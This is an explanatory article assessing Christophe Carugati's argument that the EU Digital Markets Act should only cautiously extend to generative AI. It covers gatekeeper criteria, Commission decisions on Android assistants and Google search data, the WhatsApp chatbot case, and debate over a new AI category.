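# Christophe Carugati on whether the Digital Markets Act should cover generative AI

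## Who Carugati is and how the Digital Markets Act works

Christophe Carugati is a competition-policy researcher who has written since 2023 about how European rules should treat generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. He argues that the European Commission should first monitor generative AI markets, and extend the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to them only if there is clear evidence that particular markets are likely to become entrenched. If the Commission adds a category for generative AI, he wants it to be narrow.

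The Digital Markets Act is the European Union's law on the conduct of very large online platforms. Legislators adopted it in September 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, and its list of regulated services does not include generative AI. Whether the Act covers a chatbot anyway depends on its criteria for which firms and services to regulate.

### Carugati's work and the 2025 submission

Carugati has a doctorate in law and economics from Paris II University, with a thesis on big data and competition law. He worked as a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a US technology think tank, and then at the economic think tank Bruegel, where he was an affiliate fellow until December 2023, according to Bruegel's *Christophe Carugati*. He also taught competition law at Lille University. His 2023 Bruegel papers cover search engines that answer in prose, the ties between AI and cloud computing,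 and competition between foundation models (large models on which others build applications). He wrote about generative AI again in the journal *Intereconomics* in 2024. Much of his other work covers who enforces the Act, how firms should comply with it, and how the Commission should choose the firms it regulates.

Carugati now runs Digital Competition, a research and advisory firm in Brussels, according to *Christophe Carugati*, his biography on the website of the think tank CEPA. The firm sells advice and training to businesses, law firms and government agencies. In its first annual outlook, it named AI as one of four priorities for 2025–2026, according to PPC Land's *Digital competition expert outlines four key priority areas for 2025-2026* (2025).

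The fullest statement of his position is *Digital Competition's Submission to the Commission Public Consultation* (Carugati, 2025), which he sent on 10 September 2025 for the Commission's first review of the Act. He used public information as of July 2025, the literature, and confidential interviews with two interested third parties, two national competition authorities and one gatekeeper (a firm the Act already regulates), all of whom had answered a public call for contributions. The group is small and self-selected, and outsiders cannot check what they told him. However, his argument about AI relies little on the interviews and mainly on published work, particularly studies by the think tank CERRE and the French competition authority. He takes no position on whether any gatekeeper has complied with the Act.

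Carugati states that he received no funding for the submission and that it does not reflect the views of his clients, "which include Amazon". Amazon is a gatekeeper and owns one of the largest cloud businesses, which would face new duties if the Commission applied the Act to cloud computing. This is a good reason to compare the cloud part of his argument with the views of people who don't work for Amazon, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

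### How a firm becomes a gatekeeper

The legal text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Article 2 contains a closed list of ten "core platform services":

- online intermediation services, such as marketplaces and app stores
- search engines
- social networks
- video-sharing platforms
- messaging services
- operating systems
- web browsers
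- virtual assistants
- cloud computing
- online advertising, where the firm also offers one of the other nine

A firm cannot be a gatekeeper, however large it is, unless it offers at least one of these services. If it does, it becomes a gatekeeper by meeting three criteria in Article 3. Each criterion has a numerical threshold, and a firm that passes all the thresholds is presumed to meet the criteria.

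| Criterion | Threshold that creates the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
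| Entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

The last row matters most for AI, because a service that has had a mass audience for only two years cannot trigger the presumption, whatever its size. The user counts also depend on how a service is classified. For a search engine, a business user is any business whose website is in the index, while for a marketplace it is a business that has listed an item or made a sale there.

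A firm that passes the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it. The firm can argue that, exceptionally, it does not meet the criteria despite passing the thresholds. The Commission can reject a weak argument within the same 45 days. If the argument manifestly calls into question the presumption that the firm is a gatekeeper, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. After such investigations, Apple kept iMessage out of the Act, and Microsoft kept out Bing, Edge and its advertising service. The General Court has since upheld the decision on Edge, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*.

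The Commission can also designate a firm that falls short of the thresholds if it shows through a market investigation, with a target of 12 months, that the firm meets the three criteria. It considers factors such as network effects, data advantages, how hard it is for users to switch, and whether the firm can use its strength in one business to promote another. Bostoen and Monti (2025) reviewed the first 34 designation decisions in *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act*. They describe rebuttal as protection for firms that meet the thresholds but are not real gateways, and designation on the criteria alone as a way to catch real gateways that fall below the thresholds. Carugati's worry about AI is almost entirely about regulating firms that are not entrenched.

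Competition does not necessarily rule out gatekeeper status. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that it faced strong rivals in Facebook and Instagram, and that users and businesses were on several platforms at once. According to Bostoen and Monti, the General Court treated these points as relevant but not decisive, because people who make videos may post everywhere to reach as wide an audience as possible, and so still depend on each platform. Carugati's case for waiting relies heavily on the claim that generative AI markets are competitive, but even if they are, that alone does not settle whether one provider could be a gatekeeper.

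Carugati's submission wrongly counts eight gatekeepers, seven of them American companies or their subsidiaries and one Chinese. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists seven in total. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft were designated in September 2023, and Booking in May 2024. The eighth in Carugati's count is probably X, formerly Twitter, which the submission's annex of designated firms includes with the status "Not designated". Removing X leaves six American-owned firms and ByteDance, which matches the portal.

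He also gives 26 May 2026 as the deadline for the Commission's review. The deadline was 3 May, according to Article 53 of the Act and the European Commission's *DMA Review*, and the Commission delivered its report on 28 April. He puts the maximum fine at 20 per cent of worldwide turnover, but that is the ceiling for repeated violations; the ordinary ceiling is 10 per cent, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. None of these slips affects the argument about AI. The miscount slightly affects his separate complaint that the Act falls mostly on American firms, but six out of seven supports that complaint about as well as seven out of eight.

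### What gatekeepers must do, and how this differs from competition law

A gatekeeper must comply with Articles 5, 6 and 7 within six months of designation, but only for the services named in the designation decision. Article 5 contains the duties that need the least interpretation. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from different services without the user's consent or stop businesses from offering better prices elsewhere. Article 6 contains the duties that the Commission can spell out for a particular firm in a specification decision. A gatekeeper must let users remove apps and change default settings, must not rank its own products above similar ones from rivals, and must give rivals the same access to its operating system or virtual assistant features as its own services have. If it has a search engine, it must also share search data with competitors on fair terms. Article 7 requires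 large messaging services to work with smaller ones.

Several of these duties apply to only one or two kinds of service, so firms argue over how to classify their services. ByteDance wanted TikTok classed as a video-sharing platform, but the Commission classed it as a social network, which carries heavier obligations. Microsoft argued that Outlook.com had no business users because its terms allowed only personal use. The Commission replied that people used it to send professional emails. A chatbot provider could expect similar arguments over which category its chatbot belongs to and who its business users are.

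General competition law, by contrast, prohibits anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position. To act against an abuse, the Commission normally has to define a market, show that the firm dominates it, and show that its conduct is abusive. Under the Act, the duties follow from the firm's status, and the Commission need not prove harm in each case. Legislators hoped to avoid market definition by listing services instead. Bostoen and Monti think this only partly worked, since the Commission still has to decide where one service ends and another begins. It does so without relying on competition precedents. For example, it classed TikTok as a social network although the German competition authority had held in 2022 that content services such as TikTok were outside the market for social networks.

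The Act applies alongside competition law. Article 1 leaves the prohibitions on cartels and abuse untouched, along with merger control, so a firm outside the Act is still subject to all of them. This makes waiting a defensible policy for Carugati, who would have the Commission consider whether existing law is enough before it designates cloud providers. But the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that reaching the Act's results case by case, if possible at all, would have been more expensive and taken significantly longer. The Commission is judging a law it proposed and enforces, and nobody can observe the alternative. Its point about speed is still plausible, because gatekeepers have a fixed six months to comply.

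### Three ways for the Act to reach generative AI

The Commission can apply existing duties to a service it has already designated. Carugati fully accepts this. He writes that a designation includes embedded services "such as GenAI features", so an AI answer inside Google Search falls under the rules for Google Search. The Commission needs no new designation or law. It can talk to the gatekeeper, adopt a specification decision within six months of opening proceedings, or investigate a breach. It mostly cannot regulate a standalone chatbot this way, and it cannot regulate a firm that is not a gatekeeper.

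For those, the Commission can designate a firm for a listed service for which it has not yet been designated. The AI product has to fit one of the existing definitions. The most promising is "virtual assistant", which the European Union defined as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. The provider must also meet the three criteria, either through the thresholds or through a market investigation. Three or more member states can request such an investigation, and the Commission must examine the request within four months. This route also requires no new legislation. The Commission took it for cloud computing in November 2025, and by October 2026 it had drafted a decision to designate the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan,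 2026).

A designated firm does not always face all of the Act's obligations. If a firm falls short of the thresholds and is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission may choose from only nine obligations under Article 17(4), and may impose only those needed to stop the firm from entrenching itself by unfair means. The nine include data portability and access to operating-system features but not the ban on self-preferencing. Carugati warns that extending the Act to services without entrenched providers risks distorting competition. The lighter regime reduces that risk for any AI service that fits the Act's current list of services, though the Commission would still need the evidence he asks for about where the market is heading.

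Adding generative AI to the list is much harder, and most of Carugati's caution concerns this step. Under Article 19, the Commission can open a market investigation into whether the list should grow, and has 18 months to publish a report. It can change the obligations through delegated acts, which are rules it makes without a full legislative procedure, for example by extending a duty from some listed services to others. But adding a new category requires a legislative proposal, which the European Parliament and the Council have to pass. The review held every three years can also lead to a proposal, but in April 2026 the Commission decided against amending the Act.

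Even after an amendment, the Commission would have to designate firms for the new service and give them six months to comply. The original Act took 21 months from proposal to adoption. An amendment might go faster, but if the Commission opened an investigation now, three to four years could easily pass before the first new duty applied. Gathering evidence first adds to that delay. Carugati's advice is therefore easier to accept if the Commission can deal with most of the problems in the meantime by applying existing duties and designating firms for services already on the list.

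## AI features inside services the Act already covers

Carugati's view that a designation covers embedded AI features comes from a Commission policy brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (September 2024), by Klaus Kowalski, Cristina Volpin and Zsolt Zombori. The Act's definitions support this view because they describe what a service does for its users, regardless of the technology it runs on. A search engine that uses a language model to write its answers is therefore still a search engine. Otherwise, a gatekeeper could escape its duties by rebuilding a regulated service around AI.

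Google has AI products both inside and outside its designated services. AI Overviews (summaries above the links) and AI Mode (a conversational version of search) are part of Google Search, which is designated. The Gemini app, a separate chatbot, is not one of Alphabet's eight designated services. Google therefore has no duty under the Act to let users take their Gemini conversations elsewhere, but it does have duties about how it uses Android and Google Search to promote Gemini. The Gemini name doesn't determine which rules apply, since the European Commission treats the small Gemini Nano models that come with Android phones as part of the designated operating system (*Alphabet specification proceedings*, 2026).

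### Preinstalled assistants and tying

In *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models*, Carugati (2023) connected several of the Act's duties to AI. He was concerned about leveraging, in which a firm uses its dominance in one market to promote its product in another. A model needs other products, such as search engines and office software, to reach users, so firms that own those products may have the means and a motive to do this. He presented the AI cases as hypothetical and thought the markets were competitive at the time.

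Carugati cited the Commission's 2004 decision that Microsoft had abused its dominance by preinstalling Windows Media Player on Windows. A firm could do the same with an AI app. He wrote that the Act now prevents this through Article 6(3), which requires gatekeepers to let users uninstall apps and change defaults. That overstates the duty, because a gatekeeper may still preinstall its chatbot as long as users can remove it. Many people never remove preinstalled apps. The gatekeeper may even refuse removal if the app is essential to the device and nobody else could technically offer it separately. Google or Apple could try to use that exception for an assistant built deep into the phone. The Act also requires a screen on which users choose their default search engine, browser or virtual assistant, but only for services of a kind for which the gatekeeper has been designated. Alphabet's designated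 services don't include a virtual assistant, so it need not show Android users such a screen for AI.

Article 6(4) requires gatekeepers to let users install other firms' apps and app stores. This would stop the owner of a phone's operating system from blocking a rival chatbot altogether, but it does much less about what the chatbot can do once installed.

Carugati's paper doesn't discuss Article 5(8), the Act's ban on tying, which stops a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one core platform service as a condition of using another. Critics see a gap in the ban because the extra service must be designated or at least reach the user thresholds for a listed service. If a chatbot fits none of the listed categories, the ban would not apply to a gatekeeper that made people sign up for it before using its search engine. The ban also doesn't cover an assistant that appears in an app without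 asking anyone to register.

### Access to Android for rival assistants

Article 6(7) requires that rivals get free, effective and equal access to operating-system and virtual-assistant features. In 2023 Carugati saw this as a remedy when firms lock developers into a family of products. He imagined Microsoft making developers use OpenAI's GPT models to build AI applications for Windows or Office. Article 6(7) could help with Windows, which is a designated operating system, but the Act's list of covered services doesn't include office software.

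The Commission has since applied this duty to AI. It opened specification proceedings on Android on 27 January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. About 60 per cent of European mobile users use Android, and the Commission found that several important functions were almost exclusively available to Gemini. The decision covers 11 features. Rival assistants must be able to wake to their own voice command when the screen is off, see what is on the screen if the user consents, and carry out tasks in other apps. They must also be able to run their own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must open that function to rivals at the same time. Most measures apply from August 2027 at the latest, but Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

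For five of the features, including access to other apps' data and the ability to operate those apps, Google may admit only assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants. This arrangement was not in the April draft, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises it. The five features are roughly the ones that matter most to a rival, and Google approves the certifying bodies and can suspend an assistant that it has evidence against. The Commission had earlier told Apple that who benefits from Article 6(7) must not depend on a gatekeeper's discretion. Some of the criteria are also vague and hard to test, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".

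An assistant that can read messages and spend money is riskier than a pair of headphones, so some check seems reasonable. The decision limits delay by giving Google four weeks to assess each application, but Google still has an interest in the result.

The Android decision supports Carugati's claim that the existing duties can do much to regulate AI. The Commission needed no new category, and it used the specification procedure, which he had recommended as a path to legal certainty. Specification decisions carry no fines and do not assess whether the firm has complied so far, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). But the Commission acted before anyone had shown that the market for AI assistants was entrenched. It was enough that Google controlled a designated operating system and gave its own assistant better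 access. Carugati's demand for evidence of entrenchment concerns new categories, so the decision is consistent with it. Still, the Commission can regulate much of the competition between assistants without meeting his test.

### Search data for chatbots

Article 6(11) requires gatekeepers to share anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with rival search engines. Carugati discussed this duty in 2023 because most models were limited to their training data, and few firms had an up-to-date web index or large amounts of search data. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* points out that Google is the only gatekeeper that has to share anything under the article. In Carugati's own example, Microsoft reportedly threatened to restrict rivals' access to Bing's index if they used it to build AI answer services. The duty wouldn't have helped those rivals, because Bing isn't designated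 and the article covers data about searches, not an index of web pages.

Since only search engines can claim the data, a chatbot's access depends on whether it counts as one. Google's original offer excluded chatbots. It also removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries, and hardly anyone took it up. The Commission's second decision of 16 July 2026 makes chatbots eligible if they offer search. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) on search data sets out the main conditions:

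- The service must have had at least 50,000 average monthly search users in the EU over the past year.
- The provider must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million.
- An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives any data, and check them at least once a year.
- It may use the data only to improve search, and may not train general-purpose AI models on it.

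Google can charge for the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, and sharing starts in January 2027. The data will be at least seven days old. A chatbot can use it to learn which pages people find useful for a given question, but not to find out about events from the past week. So the decision only partly solves the freshness problem Carugati described.

The Commission's specification decision for Alphabet shows that a standalone chatbot can benefit from the Act without being regulated by it. It gives less support to Carugati's preference for settling compliance through dialogue, because the Commission says it talked to Alphabet for two years before concluding that a specification decision was the fastest way to get a useful dataset. The decision may also set a precedent. If a chatbot counts as a search engine when its provider requests data, it might also count as one when the Commission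 decides whom to designate.

### A worked example: AI answers above rival answer services

In his most direct AI example, Carugati suggested in 2023 that the owner of a dominant search engine could promote its own AI answers over rivals such as ChatGPT, much as Google had promoted its own shopping service. Article 6(5) bans such self-preferencing only "in ranking and related indexing and crawling", so it wouldn't obviously cover, say, a button on a phone that opens the search engine owner's chatbot.

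Suppose someone asks Google Search how to contest a parking fine. An AI answer fills the top of the page, with a box for follow-up questions. A rival answer service has a public page on the same subject, but Google shows it as an ordinary link further down. Does this difference in treatment breach the Act?

On 23 July 2026, the Commission found that Google had favoured nine of its own services in search results, from flights and hotels to a solitaire game, and fined it €460 million. The decision provides a test. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* (2026), the Commission asked whether Google offers a service distinct from the search engine, whether third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks, and whether Google treats its own service more favourably.

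*Favourable treatment* is easy to establish. The Commission looks at how often a service appears, how much information it shows, what visual features it has, and how users can interact with it. The AI answer gets better treatment than a plain link on all of these. Google could not solve this by offering equal prominence only to services that become its business partners, because the Commission has rejected the idea that this counts as equal treatment.

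*Similarity* is harder. Google argued that a similar service has to be a real alternative for users, as in competition law. The Commission disagreed, and compares the tasks and functions of the two services. A rival that answers questions in prose would pass this test. But Google must also be ranking the rival's service, and a chatbot mostly writes its answers on request inside its own app, where there is no page for Google to rank. The example avoids this problem by using a public page, which many real chatbot answers don't have.

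Most of the dispute would be about whether the AI answer is a distinct service. The Commission accepts that search results can take any format, including direct answers. It reasons that a results unit becomes a separate service if it lets people do things unrelated to searching the internet, such as translating a phrase, or compare offers on the page with a view to buying. The same applies if Google builds the unit from a pre-selected pool of sources, as with sports results, which come mostly from licensed data. A short summary of pages Google found by searching the web looks like search in a new format. An AI answer that drafts a letter of appeal or compares lawyers' prices looks much more like another service.

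Under the rule on embedded features, the more completely an AI answer is part of Google Search, the more clearly Google's search duties cover it, but the harder it is to call it a separate service that Google is favouring. In his 2023 work on search services that answer in prose, which includes the paper *Antitrust Issues Raised by Answer Engines*, Carugati thought that these services could displace ordinary search engines. If he is right, this tension becomes sharper, because Google can say that AI answers are just what search has become, while its rivals can say that Google is using its position in ordinary search to take over a new market.

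Carugati explains that leveraging is illegal under competition law only if its potential anti-competitive effects outweigh its benefits. The Act has no such test, so if the Commission found that Google was favouring a distinct service of its own, Google would have to give similar services the same prominence or stop giving its own service that prominence.

The Commission has not yet decided whether Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode breach the Act. Its July decision left them out, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions only a continuing dialogue about Google's proposals for them. (The €890 million includes a separate fine over Google Play.) According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court interpreted "separate product" narrowly in a case about AI Overviews, but acknowledged that it is unresolved whether the summaries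 fall within the definition of a search engine. Under the Commission's test, a breach seems plausible for AI answers with shopping or booking functions and doubtful for plain summaries.

Carugati also worried in 2023 that AI answers could take readers and advertising revenue from the websites they draw on. Article 6(5) doesn't address this harm either, because a newspaper whose article Google summarises isn't necessarily offering a service similar to Google's. Carugati discussed the problem under competition law.

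### Apple Intelligence and the cost of compliance

Duties that help rivals can also discourage a gatekeeper from launching new features. In his 2025 submission, Carugati says that regulatory uncertainty kept new features from some European users. As an example, he says Apple delayed Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for its devices, amid concerns about the interoperability duties. He cites a *Financial Times* report from June 2024.

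Apple said it delayed Apple Intelligence in Europe because the Act's duties could force it to compromise the privacy and security of its products. The Commission treated the delay as Apple's choice, replying that gatekeepers were welcome to offer their services in Europe if they followed the rules. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, went further and took the delay as an admission that the features would shut out competitors.

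Some evidence suggests that the Act influenced Apple's choice. In October 2024, Apple released the features in the EU on Macs, whose operating system the Commission had not designated, but not on iPhones and iPads, whose operating systems it had. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after the American launch. They arrived with support for several European languages, so translation work may explain part of the delay. Carugati's submission came out more than five months after the European launch but does not mention it. His example is good evidence of a delay to which the Act probably contributed, but it does little to show that Europeans lose AI features permanently.

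Google still has less reason to bring new functions to Europe early, because the Android decision requires it to open them to rivals on the day its own services get them. In its *DMA Public Consultation* (2025), Alphabet complains that compliance has already made some of its services worse. Alphabet has an interest in saying so, but Carugati also reports that users could no longer click through from Google Search to Google Maps.

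### Why the WhatsApp case used competition law

In 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp, which kept rival AI assistants off the service and left users with Meta's own. After the Commission began to investigate, Meta offered rivals access for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said rivals could not sustain the fee (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal, and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free what European businesses pay for. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp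 and that technical pressures justified keeping them out (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

WhatsApp is a designated messaging service, yet the Commission used competition law rather than the Act, probably because of how the Act is worded. Article 7 covers only connections with other messaging services, and a chatbot isn't one. Articles 6(4) and 6(7) concern operating systems and virtual assistants. Article 6(12) requires fair access terms for businesses, but only from app stores, search engines and social networks.

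The case supports Carugati's argument that general competition law can deal with problems outside the Act. It also weakens a common argument for regulation, which is that antitrust is too slow. Bruegel (2026) argued in July that regulation is required to give rival AI services equal access to operating systems, and noted that antitrust remedies can take a decade. Here competition law was faster, since Meta had five working days to comply, while Google has more than a year to open Android under the Act. But the order is temporary, and the Commission could make it only because it saw a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The investigation itself has no deadline. The Commission also had to build a case about one firm's conduct, and would have to do so again if another messaging service changed its terms.

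### Adding, adapting or removing duties

For the longer term, Carugati recommended in 2025 that the Commission study whether the existing duties help or hinder innovation and competition in AI, and whether new practices create new risks. He said it should then use a market investigation to consider adding, adapting or removing duties. One national competition authority he cites also wanted a systematic analysis of how gatekeepers build AI into designated services.

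Some of these changes are easier to make than others. The Commission can adapt existing duties without new legislation, but removing a duty or creating an entirely new one requires legislation. The Commission could, for example, extend the fair-access duty in Article 6(12) to messaging services such as WhatsApp. Widening the tying ban to cover products outside the Act's list would probably need legislation, because it would change what the ban protects.

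Rivals start to receive search data in January 2027 and get most of the Android features by August 2027, so if the Commission investigated now, it would mainly learn how AI competition works without those measures. By 2028 it could look at which assistants had asked for access, which had got it, and whether anyone used them.

Another of Carugati's recommendations would make that harder. He wants the Commission to stop asking gatekeepers to report how much other firms use the opportunities the Act creates, because the law requires gatekeepers to comply but doesn't require anyone to take advantage of it. This is a fair point about legal compliance, but figures on use are some of the best evidence on whether a duty helps AI competition, and he would also have the Commission consider removing duties that have no measurable impact. The Commission could still request the figures during a market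 investigation, but without regular reports it would have trouble reconstructing what happened before the investigation began.

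## Whether generative AI should become a new category in the Act

The Act's existing duties do little about a chatbot that a firm offers on its own, so some people want to add generative AI to the list of core platform services. In September 2025 Carugati advised the Commission to wait. His argument has four steps:

1. The Act exists to deal with firms that have an entrenched and durable position, or are likely to have one soon.
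2. Generative AI markets are still competitive, and the problems that competition authorities feared have not materialised.
3. Extending the Act to services where nobody is entrenched could distort competition without enough legal or economic justification.
4. The Commission should therefore keep monitoring, and add generative AI only if there is clear evidence that specific markets are likely to become entrenched. Even then, it should add only the services most prone to consolidation.

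### Whether a category needs entrenched firms

Carugati cites Recital 15 in the Act's preamble for the claim about entrenchment, but that recital is about which firms should have duties. Under it, offering a core platform service isn't a serious concern in itself, and the rules should apply only to firms that meet the three gatekeeper criteria. Adding a service to the list doesn't make any firm a gatekeeper, because the Commission would still have to establish that a provider meets the criteria. Carugati is therefore in effect asking for evidence of entrenchment twice, once to list the service and again to designate a firm.

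According to Recital 13, legislators chose the Act's services because they are widely used, connect businesses with users and tend to have large economies of scale, strong network effects, lock-in or vertical integration. A service can have these features before any one provider is entrenched. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its review of the Act, states that several parts of the AI industry already have most of these features.

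Virtual assistants and cloud computing have been on the Act's list since 2022, but by April 2026 the Commission had not designated any firm for either. Listing a service early therefore doesn't have to lead to early regulation.

Carugati could reply that listing generative AI still has drawbacks. A firm that passes the thresholds must notify the Commission and then rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper. The Commission has received 15 rebuttals. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened market investigations into the other five. So the thresholds quite often catch services that aren't real gateways, and they might do so more often in a market as new as generative AI. A badly drawn category would also be hard to fix, since removing it would take new legislation.

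Listing generative AI would also immediately affect existing gatekeepers by closing the gap in the Act's ban on tying. Google could no longer require people to sign up for a sufficiently popular chatbot to use its search engine, even if the chatbot was not entrenched. Supporters of a new category would count this as a benefit.

These costs seem modest for firms with tens of millions of European users. The distortion Carugati warns about would come mostly from designation, and he doesn't explain how it would happen in AI. OpenAI is probably the best example for his case. It competes with Google in search, and requiring it to share search data with rivals before it has a lasting position could weaken one of the main challengers to an existing gatekeeper. This is a good reason to be careful about designating OpenAI, but a much weaker reason to keep generative AI off the Act's list of categories.

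### How competitive generative AI is

In 2023, when Carugati first called foundation models a competitive market, developers were releasing many open models, which others could download and adapt. Adapting them looked very cheap. That April, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a chatbot called Koala with less than $100 of computing time. Human raters judged its answers at least as good as ChatGPT's in more than half of cases.

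The $100 covered only the last stage of training. The Berkeley team started from LLaMA, which Meta had trained at far greater cost, and some of the conversations they trained it on contained ChatGPT's own answers. Several of the same researchers soon tested the limits of this kind of imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained models of various sizes on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's output. Raters again liked the answers, but on more targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data contained many similar tasks. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models, which is the expensive part of training.

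Training a leading model has become more expensive. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Koala showed that a small team could cheaply build a product on someone else's model, but it is little evidence of how many firms could afford to build a leading model themselves.

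For his 2025 claim that the markets "remain competitive", Carugati refers to recent studies but cites only one, *What Policy Interventions for a Competitive AI Sector?* by Zach Meyers and Marc Bourreau, which the think tank CERRE published that July. It may well have been right at the time, but it is now 17 months old, and the number of people using AI services has changed a lot since. OpenAI publishes the average monthly number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search features:

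| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| Reported as of October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The two earliest figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the next from The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

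This growth partly supports Carugati, because it shows that a newcomer could still attract a huge audience in a field where Google was dominant. It also shows that an AI service can become very large while regulators are still studying the market. Growth has slowed from almost fourfold between the first two figures to 17 per cent between the last two. ChatGPT might be running out of new users, or rivals might be attracting them, but the totals don't show which. They also don't show how many people use other assistants as well, or how easily they would switch.

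The Act is also less about competition between models than about gatekeepers, the firms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Suppose there are twenty good models, but most people in a city ask the same assistant where to eat. The city's restaurants then depend on that assistant, even if another firm could train a rival cheaply. Carugati's evidence is mostly about whether firms can build and obtain models. To show that nobody is becoming a gatekeeper, he would need evidence that businesses can easily reach the same people in other ways.

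### The case for a new category

Yaşar, Chong, Dong and colleagues made an early case for a new category in *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023). They argued that generative AI systems could become gateways to other AI-based services, and that the EU should list certain AI software as a core platform service and treat some developers as gatekeepers. They also noticed the gap in the tying ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?*.

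A simpler argument is that the Act's list of categories is closed. ICLE, a US law and economics research centre, points out that a standalone AI service that fits no listed category is outside the Act, however important it becomes.

Many respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation on AI wanted the law changed. Some proposed a category for generative AI that would include both models and chatbots, while others proposed rewriting the definition of a search engine to include AI services. Some wanted to require gatekeepers to hand over model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or users' chat histories. Publishers wanted an explicit ban on self-preferencing through AI.

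A single category would be unlikely to serve all these purposes well. The businesses that depend on a foundation model are the developers who build on it, while those that depend on a chatbot are more likely to be shops, hotels and newspapers that want it to mention them. Transferring a chat history would help someone change chatbots but would not help a developer change models. Carugati is therefore right that any new category should be narrow. However, he doesn't say which markets he considers most likely to consolidate or what evidence would persuade him, so the Commission could follow his advice without knowing when to stop waiting.

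AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, strengthen the gateway argument. Someone who searches for a hotel sees a page of options and picks one. If an agent makes the booking, the hotels it leaves out may never get to compete for that customer. Carugati acknowledges that others see agents as "a category not yet fully captured" by the Act, citing Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer's report *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025). CERRE published both that report and the study he uses as evidence of competition.

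Bostoen and Krämer consider whether agents could fall under existing categories, including web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. An agent that books hotels, for example, provides access to other services, so it fits the definition of a virtual assistant better than an ordinary chatbot does. Agents are therefore a strong reason to regulate some AI services, but a weaker reason to create a new category.

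### The case against any extension

A smaller group of respondents to the consultation, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, wanted the Commission to be cautious about intervening in AI at all. They argued that competition is strong, that AI doesn't have the structural problems of other digital services, and that regulation would be premature. Firms that might face new duties have an interest in this conclusion. ICLE adds that the Commission seems aware of the comparative advantages of traditional antitrust.

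Carugati agrees with this group about timing and about the state of competition. Unlike them, he sees consolidation as a real possibility that the Commission should watch for, and he would accept a new category if the evidence appeared. He disagrees with supporters of a new category mainly about what to do under uncertainty. They think acting too late is worse than regulating a competitive market by mistake, because an entrenched firm is hard to dislodge, and he thinks the reverse.

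The Act was partly a response to the first kind of error, but it also has safeguards against the second, including rebuttals and lighter duties for firms that are not yet entrenched. Carugati's submission doesn't discuss the lighter duties when it argues against extending the Act.

### Would ChatGPT be a gatekeeper?

ChatGPT is the most obvious candidate. OpenAI is worth far more than the Act's €75 billion threshold, and it offers ChatGPT across the EU. Whether OpenAI could be a gatekeeper depends on which category ChatGPT falls into and how the Commission counts its users.

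On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other risks from online services. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* describes the decision as a fairly simple calculation, because ChatGPT search had passed that law's threshold of 45 million monthly users. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web.

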